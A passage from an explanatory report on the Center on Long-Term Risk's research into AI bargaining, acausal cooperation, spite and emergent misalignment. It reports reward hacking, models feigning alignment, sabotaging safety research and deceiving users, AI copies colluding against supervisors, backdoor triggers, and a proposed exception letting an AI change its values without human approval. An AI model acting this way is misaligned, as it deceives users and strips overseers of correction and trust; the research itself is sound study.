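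The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples that paired surrogate threats with the model's usual responses to ordinary threats. The third used three separate conversations, in which the model decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and responded to the rewritten version. The fourth was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned the model for the rewriting. In both, the final conversation did not reveal that the original threat was harmless, so the model could not refuse for that reason.

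Fine-tuning and one of the three-step methods worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The researchers also tested for side effects, such as a model acting to stop people from burning money when nobody had made a threat. The three-step methods did best here because they leave a model's behaviour unchanged unless the model detects a surrogate threat. Prompting and fine-tuning had strong undesirable effects in some tests.

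The experiments show that a model can come close to meeting one of Baumann's conditions, giving in as often as before, but not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch targets. The models could only give in or refuse, while a real agent might call the police or make a counteroffer. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models companies now use as agents, so the methods may rank differently today.

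### CLR's agenda and its proposals to AI companies

In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk narrowed the focus of its conceptual research, and DiGiovanni posted its agenda for SPIs in April 2026. He considers SPIs unusually robust because the agents do not have to agree on what is fair and because, with surrogate goals or renegotiation, each can keep making its original demands. The agenda concentrates on mistakes that might prevent advanced AIs from using SPIs.

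Some of these mistakes could look like sensible safety measures. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. Developers may disagree, since a misaligned AI could misuse an exception that applies only when nobody can check on it.

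CLR is asking AI companies for cheap precautions like this one, and says it is not pushing for expensive or far-reaching changes to training. It plans to write a pitch for the technical staff who decide how to train and deploy models, with examples of current models making commitments that would rule out SPIs. Companies could also add good explanations of SPIs to their training data, and CLR may give them a checklist of risk factors. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) proposes how to look for such failures in models and what to count as a clear one. CLR wants to share the results with companies' safety teams.

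DiGiovanni warns that this work could backfire. Training a model to keep SPIs available might have "large and negative off-target effects" on the rest of its behaviour, which is one reason he wants to correct narrow errors and leave a model's general style of bargaining alone. Promoting SPIs could also undermine them, because developers who expect a surrogate goal to protect them later may take more risks now, which would give others less reason to cooperate. He quotes Oesterheld's example of a person who makes many decisions differently in the meantime because they plan to let an AI with a surrogate goal manage their resources in 20 years.

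An agent could guard against this by making the same demands whether or not its opponent takes part in the SPI, but DiGiovanni shows that this may not be enough. Because it expects an SPI, an agent might demand 60% in either case, when it would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that its opponent would refuse. Some researchers therefore want a stricter rule, under which the agent must make the same demands as it would have made with that knowledge. DiGiovanni is undecided on whether this rule is necessary. If it is, developers would probably have to give an AI its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets its demands still has something to lose.

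When the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) posted the agenda on LessWrong, a commenter asked for a list of concrete scenarios in which SPIs should help. The commenter was told that such scenarios were important but was asked what kind of example they had in mind. In the agenda, CLR does mention historical precedents, such as single combat in place of a battle, and promises to discuss where the comparison fails. CLR plans to get more feedback from experts in 2027 and says it would not be surprised if its priorities changed.

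## Cooperation with agents one can never meet

In August 2017, about a year after he thought of surrogate goals, Oesterheld published *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, a paper of roughly a hundred pages. In it, he argues that agents can cooperate even if they live in parts of the universe that no signal can ever connect, and that altruists on Earth should act differently as a result. He describes this as "an extraordinary claim". The idea was first called multiverse-wide superrationality, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* uses a newer name, evidential cooperation in large worlds. It is a form of acausal cooperation, which means cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other but whose decisions are correlated.

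### Playing against an exact copy

In Clifton's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy in an identical room, and both decide deterministically, they will make the same choice. They lose 1 each if they cooperate and 2 each if they defect. A player who cooperates can be certain that the copy will too, even though the player does not cause it to.

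Oesterheld moves from copies to people who merely think alike, using a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and reply without talking to each other. Anyone who answers C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and anyone who answers D gets $5. Everyone gets $5 if all answer D and $38 if all answer C. In the letter, Hofstadter says he chose them because they reason in similar ways about such puzzles. Each of them can therefore expect the others to reach the same answer, and Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds "superrationality". The similarity does not have to be perfect. Answering C is the better choice if it makes each of the others 14 percentage points more likely to do so too, because 14% of $38 is more than $5.

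A player called Dennis would not do better with the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", because people who think like him would each make an exception for themselves, and everyone would defect.

Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much between people on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about what others will do than our own choice provides. He imagines a postal worker who sees that a player has chosen to cooperate and reveals that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. If the worker's predictions are almost always right, the player learns nothing more about the others by cooperating and might as well defect and take the $5. If the worker tells everyone the same thing, nearly everyone defects, and they all end up poorer than if they had known nothing. We have no such information about agents in distant parts of the universe.

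### From one copy to a very large universe

The universe probably extends far beyond what we can observe, perhaps infinitely far, and some physical theories add further universes. Oesterheld calls any world of this size a multiverse. It would have so many inhabitants that some of them probably reason about decisions much as we do. Their goals may still differ greatly from ours, since the same way of making decisions can serve almost any goal.

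Suppose A and B are two such agents. Each can produce either 10 units for its own values, or 8 for its own and 8 for the other's. The table shows the totals, with A's first.

| | B works for its own values | B works for both |
|---|---|---|
| A works for its own values | 10, 10 | 18, 8 |
| A works for both | 8, 18 | 16, 16 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. A gives up 2 units by working for both, whatever B does, but each gets 16 units instead of 10 if both do it. If their decisions match perfectly, each should work for both. If the match is imperfect, A should still work for both as long as doing so raises the probability that B does the same by more than 25 percentage points. A gains 8 units when B works for both, and a quarter of that makes up for the 2 units A gives up.

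A will never see the 8 units that B produces for it, so A benefits from the exchange only if it cares about what happens in B's part of the universe. Someone who cares only about events on Earth would gain nothing from such an exchange.

With more than two agents, the exchange also does not have to be mutual. A may have a reason to help an agent that can do nothing for A, because other agents that can help A face similar choices and reason in the same way. The number of agents that take advantage of A's generosity does not matter, as long as A's choice is correlated with the choices of enough cooperators.

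Oesterheld argues that agents should not favour their own values even slightly in such a compromise. If A and B each count their own values double, neither will give up 10 units to produce 15 for the other, although each would gain 5 if both did. To get the full benefit, all the agents should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals.

### What follows for people who want to reduce suffering

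Oesterheld imagines a suffering reducer in a world where little suffering is left. She can reduce it further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere with other values. Normally she would reduce the suffering. But an agent elsewhere who cares mainly about art may live in a world already full of interesting things, where loneliness, war and the suffering of wild animals continue because nobody with the power to stop them cared. That agent could relieve a lot of suffering without giving up much art. If the two think alike, the suffering reducer's choice to create the happy society is evidence that the other agent will choose to relieve suffering, and suffering in the universe as a whole may fall.

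Her own aim therefore gives her a reason to respect other people's goals, even if nobody on Earth could reward or punish her. This reason also counts against destroying a world whose inhabitants value it, an act that strict negative utilitarians otherwise have few principled reasons to reject. In practice, Oesterheld recommends promoting cooperation on Earth, moral pluralism and moral reflection.

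He is less enthusiastic about persuading people to adopt one's own values. If suffering reducers campaign for their ethics, this is evidence that agents with opposing values are campaigning for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out. This conclusion was awkward for an institute whose founders had spent years arguing for suffering-focused ethics, though campaigns for more reflection, or for concerns that many value systems share, would avoid the problem.

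### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists reject the first step because they hold that a rational agent considers only what an action causes. A player cannot affect the copy, and defecting saves the player 1 unit whatever the copy does. Evidential decision theorists also count what an action indicates about the rest of the world, so they cooperate.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, the dispute closely resembles one about Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed one holds either $1 million or nothing. A reliable predictor has put the million in the closed box only if it expected the player to take just that box. Taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, but people who take both usually find the closed box empty. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers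 would take both boxes and 20% only the closed one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Oesterheld still finds the arguments against the causal view, which favors taking both, much more convincing.

Treating one's own choices as evidence can look foolish. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a gene makes people fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99% to 89%, but someone who worries that chewing it indicates the gene might avoid it and be worse off. Oesterheld replies that the gene influences the choice from outside, whereas two similar agents make the same choice because they go through the same reasoning. Some decision theories therefore recommend both cooperating with a copy and chewing the gum. A person who has read these figures and thought them over is also no longer simply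 following a craving, so their decision may reveal little about their genes.

He also points out that a causal decision theorist who expects to be copied tomorrow would want to commit today to cooperating, because the commitment would cause all the copies to cooperate. This argument doesn't apply to distant strangers, who already exist and are not copied from anyone here.

Another reply is to hedge. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), by William MacAskill, Oesterheld and three co-authors, argues that an altruist who is unsure between the two theories should follow the evidential one, even if she thinks the causal one is considerably more likely to be right. She loses only a little by cooperating if the causal theory is right, but much more is at stake if the evidential theory is right, because her choice is then evidence about what a vast number of similar agents will do. The argument requires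 a common scale for measuring the stakes under both theories, and it gives no reason to cooperate to someone who is certain of the causal theory.

### Weak correlations and unknown values

Few distant agents will be close to exact copies of us, so our choices may indicate very little about theirs. Oesterheld answers that there are enough of these agents to make up for the weak correlation. If our cooperating makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. Some agents might tend to do the opposite of what we do, but this can't be the general pattern, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C act alike.

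Numbers alone are not enough, though. Suppose a billion agents share A's values and another billion share B's, and each can produce either 10 units for its own values or 8 units for each set of values. If A works for both, every other agent becomes one percentage point more likely to do the same. The extra 10 million cooperators with B's values produce 80 million units for A's values. The extra 10 million with A's values each produce 2 fewer units for those values, a loss of 20 million, which leaves A with a net gain of 60 million.

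Now suppose A's choice shifts the agents with B's values by only a fifth of a point. They then contribute 16 million units, but the loss is still 20 million, so A would have done better to be selfish. To avoid a net loss in this example, A's choice must be at least a quarter as strong a sign of what agents with B's values will do as it is for agents with A's values. A larger universe does not change this, because the gain and the loss grow in proportion.

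DiGiovanni (2025), of CLR, makes an objection of this kind in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He thinks it plausible that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't, and doubts that evidential cooperation should guide the actions of humans or early AIs. Oesterheld argued in 2017 that agents who use the same decision theory can have all kinds of values. This shows that agents with different values can be correlated, but not how strongly, and nobody can observe the agents to find out.

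We also don't know what they want. Oesterheld hopes to get at least weak evidence from biological and cultural evolution, which may push intelligent species elsewhere towards some of the same concerns. Until we know more, he would promote things that many value systems are likely to favour and leave the details to better-informed descendants.

Cooperation brings less benefit if agents think that few others hold any particular foreign set of values. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, calculates this for two kinds of agents who divide their resources between their own values and the other kind's. When returns grow as the square root of the investment, agents who believe that half of all the others are of the other kind should spend half of their resources on the other kind's values, and each gains about 41% compared with being selfish. If they believe that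 only a quarter of the others are of the other kind, they should spend a tenth and gain about 5%. The benefit falls so quickly because each kind expects less help and also gives less. With logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, more of the benefit remains.

Even agents who know each other's values may fail to settle on the same compromise. In one of Oesterheld's examples, three players can send each other cake but cannot talk. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each. The second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla but has three vanilla cakes. The third likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. All three would gain if the first ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, the second with one strawberry cake, and the third with two vanilla cakes. But infinitely many other divisions would also benefit everyone, so the players have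 to guess which one the others have in mind.

Treutlein suggests using the solution that John Nash proposed for ordinary bargaining, because agents who cannot communicate might all choose it. He also shows that this compromise is sometimes unstable, because a group of agents could do better by leaving it and cooperating only among themselves. These difficulties do not necessarily defeat the basic argument for cooperating, but they make it hard for someone who accepts it to know what to do differently day to day. CLR now states that the subject is not one of its research priorities.

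### Making AIs wiser before they trade

Advanced AIs might be able to go further than people, because two AIs that could simulate each other could work out the terms of an agreement without ever being in contact. This is called acausal trade. In 2017 Oesterheld thought that the most important practical step was perhaps to ensure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. Treutlein later warned that promoting this kind of cooperation could make other risks from AI worse. For instance, copies of an AI that cooperate because they think alike might decline to report each other to their human supervisors.

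An AI might also make a bad deal. The postal worker's players would have done better to commit to cooperating before they heard the prediction. Oesterheld gives a starker example, in which a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 after tails. Someone who commits in advance to paying gains $4,950 on average, although after tails they would rather keep the money. Agents that understand this have a reason to decide early and stick to their decision, which is dangerous if they decided badly.

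An AI might, for example, be so worried about conflict that it commits to accepting any offer above 20% of what is at stake. Its trading partners could then offer it only 21%. The AI may not have thought of a better policy, such as rejecting low offers just often enough that nobody profits from making them.

In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote summaries, for collaborators in what it calls the acausal safety community, of earlier internal work on an "overseer's manual" for preventing high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade. One summary, a public post, describes ways AIs might need to become "wiser" before they do anything irreversible. Wisdom here means sound views on questions that no experiment can settle, such as which decision theory is right, what makes a belief rational, and how to allow for possibilities one has not thought of.

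Leaving these questions to AIs would be easier but risky, because the first AIs to take them on will shape the views of their successors. An AI that obeys people and excels at tasks whose results they can check may still approach philosophy in a way those people would reject after longer thought. CLR's researchers have therefore explored "open-minded" commitments, which an agent revises when it discovers a possibility it had overlooked. They don't yet know how to specify such a commitment precisely. It has to let the AI correct its early mistakes without allowing so much revision that others cannot rely on the commitment.

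CLR also considers safe Pareto improvements a promising approach to this kind of bargaining. It planned to hire a community coordinator in 2026, whose tasks would include coordinating researchers on acausal safety. But CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) does not list acausal safety as a separate research stream.

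## Malicious traits in people and in language models

An agent that wants others to suffer has a reason to keep causing suffering and to look for more victims, whereas an AI that is indifferent to suffering will cause it only when doing so serves another purpose. Sotala and Gloor had already named sadistic and vengeful people as a possible cause of s-risks, and in 2020 CLR funded work on how to keep such people out of power. CLR's empirical researchers now study how a language model could acquire a malicious character and how developers could prevent it.

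### Tyrants and the dark tetrad

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes malevolence with four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others for their own gain. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are bold, callous and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadists enjoy other people's pain. People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, so some psychologists suspect a common "dark factor", similar to the general factor of intelligence. Slight tendencies are common; many people, for example, enjoy seeing a political opponent have a harmless mishap. Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few people whose traits are extreme.

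Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on former friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler ordered his men to film the slow hanging of the people who had plotted to kill him in 1944, and his minister Albert Speer remembered that Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly.

This does not prove that the leaders' cruelty caused the deaths of millions. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. The lawless conditions that allow dictatorships also favour people willing to murder their rivals, and power itself may corrupt leaders. Althaus and Baumann think extremist ideologies have plausibly done more damage than leaders' personalities. But they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm, though they also governed in calmer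 times. Tens of millions of people already oppose dangerous ideologies or work for political stability, while hardly anyone works on malevolence.

Past tyrants all eventually died, but Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin with an obedient superhuman AI who can live forever as an uploaded mind and has nobody left to restrain him. In a less extreme case, a malevolent head of an AI project might ignore warning signs or make threats that a more decent person would not. Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders raise long-term risks in these ways, and they call the evidence fairly weak.

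### Testing people for malevolence

Psychologists mostly measure these traits with interviews and questionnaires, and an intelligent person can lie in both. A malevolent person with good self-control has no reason to see a therapist and will probably never go to prison, where researchers find most of the psychopaths they study. One widely used checklist has 20 items in two groups, the first covering cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the second impulsiveness, anger and unrealistic goals. Althaus and Baumann fear people who score high on the first group and low on the second, because such people can wait and plan.

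They therefore want tests that people cannot easily manipulate. Former colleagues could report on a candidate, though a malevolent person may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might one day reveal pleasure at the sight of someone in pain. But researchers would have to develop such a test on known cases, most of whom are impulsive people who got caught.

Even a good test for malevolence would make many mistakes if the trait were rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates for high office are malevolent, and that a test catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It then flags about 59 people, of whom about 50 are not malevolent. If 100 of the candidates are malevolent, because ambitious and ruthless people seek power more often, the same test flags 135 people, 90 of them correctly. A test would therefore be more useful if malevolent people are overrepresented among leaders. Althaus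 and Baumann suspect that they are, but nobody knows by how much.

A government could also use such a test to brand its opponents as psychopaths. Some people may find it unfair to judge people by traits they cannot change instead of by what they have done. Althaus and Baumann reply that applicants for top-secret security clearances already accept interviews with their former spouses and reviews of their psychiatric records, and that a test could do some good even if only a few companies or ministries used it. This is a reasonable answer for democracies, but a dictator already in power would refuse the test, so it would have to come into use before a crisis.

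Althaus and Baumann's most controversial topic is genetic selection. If parents come to choose embryos for intelligence, the two would want them to screen out embryos with a very high genetic risk of dark traits, perhaps the top 1%. They stress that they do not advocate genetic enhancement itself, and they think public campaigning for screening would be premature. A totalitarian state could label rebelliousness "antisocial" and select against it. They are more comfortable with political measures such as reducing polarisation, although many people already work on those.

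In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists the problem as "sometimes recommended". It thinks working on it could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

### Games that reward spite

Althaus and Baumann also described how an AI might become malevolent without any malevolent human being involved. Psychopathy and sadism evolved in some people, which suggests that these traits were useful in some circumstances. If AIs learn by competing with each other, training could favour similar traits for the same reason.

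The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) concentrated on one of these traits, spite. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines it as "a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences", at least under some conditions. "Terminal" means that the agent wants this for its own sake. Hurting an opponent only to win a war is therefore not spiteful, but accepting a loss to hurt them after winning is. CLR focuses on preferences because agents generally try to preserve them, so an early influence on how spiteful an AI is might last even if developers failed to align it.

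Training on games with a fixed total could produce spite by accident. If two players divide 10 points, an agent that wants as many points as possible plays exactly like one that wants its opponent to have as few as possible, so a trainer cannot tell from the score which of the two has emerged. They differ only in other games. If an agent can choose either 6 points for each player or 5 for itself and 1 for its opponent, the first agent takes the 6 and the second takes the 5. An agent trained to win by the largest margin would also take the 5, since it then leads by 4 points instead of drawing. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* therefore advises developers not to select agents by their performance relative to others, and to filter out human feedback that might reward spite.

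The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) tested whether reinforcement learning on such games makes models spiteful elsewhere. CLR described this work as unpublished in its review of 2025, and it listed no paper on spite among its publications for the first half of 2026. Training might not rule out spite, for the reasons given above, but a model that has learned only to win a game may still be friendly outside it.

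Less spiteful AIs might also be easier to exploit, since opponents would have less to fear from them. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) doubts that this drawback outweighs the benefits, partly because opponents would first have to notice the change. A more serious difficulty is that work on reducing spite would matter most if alignment failed, and CLR finds it very unclear how an AI's goals would depend on its training in that case.

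### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

A language model could also pick up malice from its training text, because it learns to imitate writing by and about every kind of person. In 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and five others published *Emergent Misalignment*, the first paper on an effect that made this worry more concrete. Warncke worked at CLR, and Taylor (2025) lists him as a lead author of the paper in *Summer Update 2025*.

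The researchers fine-tuned models that companies had already trained to be helpful and harmless on answers containing code with security holes. As expected, the models then wrote insecure code. But they also asserted that humans should be enslaved, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open model from the Qwen family.

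Two control conditions help to explain the result. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models also stayed aligned when they were trained on equally insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, where nobody was being deceived. The misaligned models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user dangerous code.

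How often the models misbehave depends on the model and on the test. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a later study led by CLR, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) asked each model eight open questions and collected 100 answers to each question. Another language model rated the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. Answers below 50 counted as misaligned, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports emergent misalignment rates between 6.6% and 7.3% for three models with 6.9 billion parameters. These rates are far too high for a product, but they also mean that the models usually behaved normally.

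Mia Taylor, then CLR's interim research director, and four co-authors tested a milder kind of misbehaviour called reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. For example, if a model is asked for a program that adds any two numbers, but the program is tested only on 2 + 3, the model can pass by writing one that always returns 5. Taylor's team trained models on examples of such cheating in harmless tasks, and the models again became misaligned more broadly. Training on similar examples without the cheating did not have this effect.

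In another case, the training data contained no misbehaviour. Anders Woodruff, working with CLR, created a set of short conversations about art, music and buildings in which the assistant has unpopular tastes, such as liking Soviet housing blocks or solos on an out-of-tune recorder. GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on these conversations, but not after training on ones with popular tastes. Developers therefore cannot prevent the effect just by removing harmful examples. However, another language model classified the answers, and it may have counted some merely contrarian ones as misaligned.

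A reader of the post *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* wondered whether this was good news, since the models seem to have learned a general concept of good and bad. Good habits might then spread to new situations as bad ones do. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a less encouraging result. Researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film of the series. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator.

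### Personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) explains these results with personas, which it loosely defines as "collections of correlated propensities". Some traits often occur together in human writing. For example, a person who sabotages a customer's program is more likely than others to lie and to hold people in contempt. According to CLR's *A Case for Model Persona Research*, a model learns many such bundles from its training text, and later training strengthens a combination of them that forms the familiar helpful assistant. If the training data then contains a few traits from a different bundle, the model may express the rest of that bundle too.

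Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reached a similar view. Its *Persona selection model* describes the assistant as a human-like character that later training refines but does not fundamentally change. This would explain why Claude, once trained to cheat on programming tasks, also sabotaged safety research.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* argues that an indifferent misaligned AI would be much better than an actively malicious one. The center's earlier empirical work mostly measured traits that could lead to suffering through conflict. The new agenda covers how such traits arise and how to steer them, and it includes AIs that might want to cause suffering outside any conflict. It therefore gives more attention to spite, sadism and punitiveness (the wish to punish). Many people consider punitiveness a virtue in moderation, and developers might reinforce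 it without noticing.

The idea of a persona may not fit more advanced systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) acknowledges that a perfectly rational AI's behaviour would follow from its goals, beliefs and decision-making, which would leave nothing for a persona to explain. Strong optimisation might also produce certain traits regardless of a model's initial character, and a superintelligence might have a character unlike any human's. A commenter on CLR's post added that today's models no longer just play characters, because long training on tasks in which they see the results of their own actions gives them something closer to a self. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critical post from 2026, calls persona theory an incomplete account of current and future AI behaviour.

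### Inoculation prompting

CLR's best-known remedy looks like a mistake at first, because it involves asking a model for the very behaviour that developers want to avoid. Tan and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They start with training data that teaches a wanted and an unwanted trait together.
2. They add an instruction to the data that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish."
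3. They fine-tune the model on the changed data in the usual way.
4. They remove the instruction and test the model.

In the simplest experiment, the data were correct answers to school mathematics problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. The table shows how often a small Qwen model later expressed only one of the two traits when the test instruction told it merely to be helpful and concise.

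| Training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2% | 0% |
| Instruction asks for Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Instruction asks for capitals | 0% | 96% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model had learned both traits. When the training instruction asked for Spanish, the model usually answered in English, in capital letters, although its training data included no examples of such answers. The method is sensitive to wording. Without the request to be concise at the end of the test instruction, the figure fell from 75% to 35%.

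This is probably because a model changes most in response to text it did not expect. Suppose it gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%. The usual measure of error in training, the negative logarithm of the probability, is then about 4.6, and training pushes the model strongly towards Spanish. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 99%, the error is only 0.01, and training barely pushes the model towards Spanish. The model still has to learn the capitals, which the instruction did not mention.

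Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by teaching a model that a character called Alice speaks German. The instruction "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation against German, but it failed on a model that had not learned about Alice. Other results fit the explanation less well. They trained a second model on random numbers written by a model that loved owls, and the second model then named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time instead of 10%. Instructions to love owls and to hate owls both prevented this, but an instruction to love birds did not. In this case the word "owl" seems to matter more than the meaning of the instruction.

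To reduce emergent misalignment, the researchers told the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. In the three models above, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a fall from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%. The models still learned the narrow habit, so a model trained on insecure code kept writing it.

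The method can also protect against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. One data set combined 6,000 examples of insecure code that contained a trigger with 6,000 examples of secure code that did not. An instruction that described the assistant as evil only when it saw "an unusual token" prevented most of the damage. The researchers did not have to know the trigger, but they had to suspect that there was one, because instructions that did not mention a trigger worked much less well.

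Inoculation does not remove a trait completely. Some instructions about writing code could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models, even though the instructions did not ask for malice. Models trained on insecure code framed as educational also showed broad misalignment when researchers mentioned a cybersecurity class. The educational framing in the original experiment may therefore have been an unintended inoculation that left the models able to behave badly in the right context. The later conference version of *Inoculation Prompting* changed "can suppress" to "can reduce" in its title's description of how the method affects the expression of traits.

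### Anthropic's findings and the results of 2026

Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic developed the same technique at the same time. They worked with models that learn to cheat on software tests and added a request to cheat to every training prompt. Both groups fine-tuned models on fixed examples, whereas companies also train them by reinforcement learning.

Anthropic then studied reinforcement learning on programming tasks that it uses to train its products. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model learned to cheat and became strongly misaligned, cooperating with malicious users, sabotaging work and pretending to be aligned. Anthropic found three remedies: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and inoculation. Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions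 worked well there, whereas the fellows' fine-tuning experiments had needed very specific ones. That is encouraging because developers often cannot predict how a model will cheat.

Anthropic had also trained its model on synthetic documents, which may have contributed to the result. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models and again got consistent reward hacking. But the post summarising these studies describes models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone and did not become egregiously misaligned. Learning to cheat therefore does not always lead to malice, and nobody yet knows exactly when it does.

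CLR researchers have questioned how well inoculation works. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) show that even a fixed, arbitrary instruction can keep a trait from spreading, because the model learns to express the trait only when that instruction is present. Part of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from testing the model without the instruction, and wanted traits can weaken for the same reason. The effect varies so much between experiments that they could not give a general estimate of its size. Rewording the instruction from one example to the next sometimes preserved the wanted traits, but often suppressed the unwanted ones less.

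Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of additional weights that they first train to produce the unwanted trait. They attach it to the model and freeze it while a second adapter learns from the mixed data, then discard the first and keep the second. They report that this suppresses emergent misalignment more strongly than the instruction does and also works for traits that are hard to bring out with an instruction. One popular explanation of inoculation is that the model behaves well because it has been told that cheating is acceptable during training. The result counts against this explanation, since an adapter gives the model no information about its situation.

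### From bad answers to astronomical suffering

A chatbot that praises slavery is a long way from an AI that causes suffering on an astronomical scale, and most of the answers in these experiments do not show the motive that CLR worries about. An assistant can recommend dangerous medicine or say it wants to rule humanity without wanting anyone to be in pain, and a single alignment score does not distinguish sadism from greed or recklessness. To study malice, researchers need tests in which a model gains nothing else by hurting someone, such as the choice between 6 points and 5 described above.

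A malicious motive would also have to be stable. *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2026), a list of projects by CLR's staff, notes that an AI needs a coherent idea of its own goals and abilities to carry out complicated plans, especially across many copies of itself. A model that gives a misaligned answer one time in fourteen does not obviously have such an idea. The experiments may show how easily a model takes on a role, and it might drop that role just as easily. This is only partly reassuring. Warncke, Riché and Tan worry most about a highly capable model whose propensities change unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and such a model could do great harm before it changed back.

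Evidence from real use points more towards indifference than malice. According to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, which evaluates AI models, AI agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of agents taking egregious steps to gain long-term power. An agent that cheats to finish its work may be very dangerous, but it has no interest in making anyone suffer.

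The trait would then have to survive into much more powerful systems. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how behaviour can pass from older models to new ones, because companies train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. The owl experiment shows that this text doesn't have to mention the trait. But developers test and retrain their models many times, and a trait that a narrow data set can create may be just as easy to remove. Finally, the malicious AI would need lasting power over a large number of minds that can suffer.

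If each of these four conditions had a one in ten chance of being met, given the ones before it, the chance of all four being met would be one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and a single project could affect several conditions at once. Even so, a high rate of bad answers in a chat is weak evidence that the final outcome is likely. As with CLR's work on bargaining, the case for the research rests on a small chance of an enormous loss.

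The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) writes in its agenda that no specific route to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely, so it looks for insights that would be useful in many scenarios. It calls persona research "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful AIs will resemble today's. Even if no AI ever became sadistic, a better understanding of how habits spread would improve ordinary safety training. For the same reason, companies with far larger budgets now do much of this research themselves, and a small institute adds most by studying questions those companies have little reason to pursue. In the summer of 2026, CLR announced that it would narrow its empirical work to malevolent personas.

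## Relations with the wider movement, funding and the move to London

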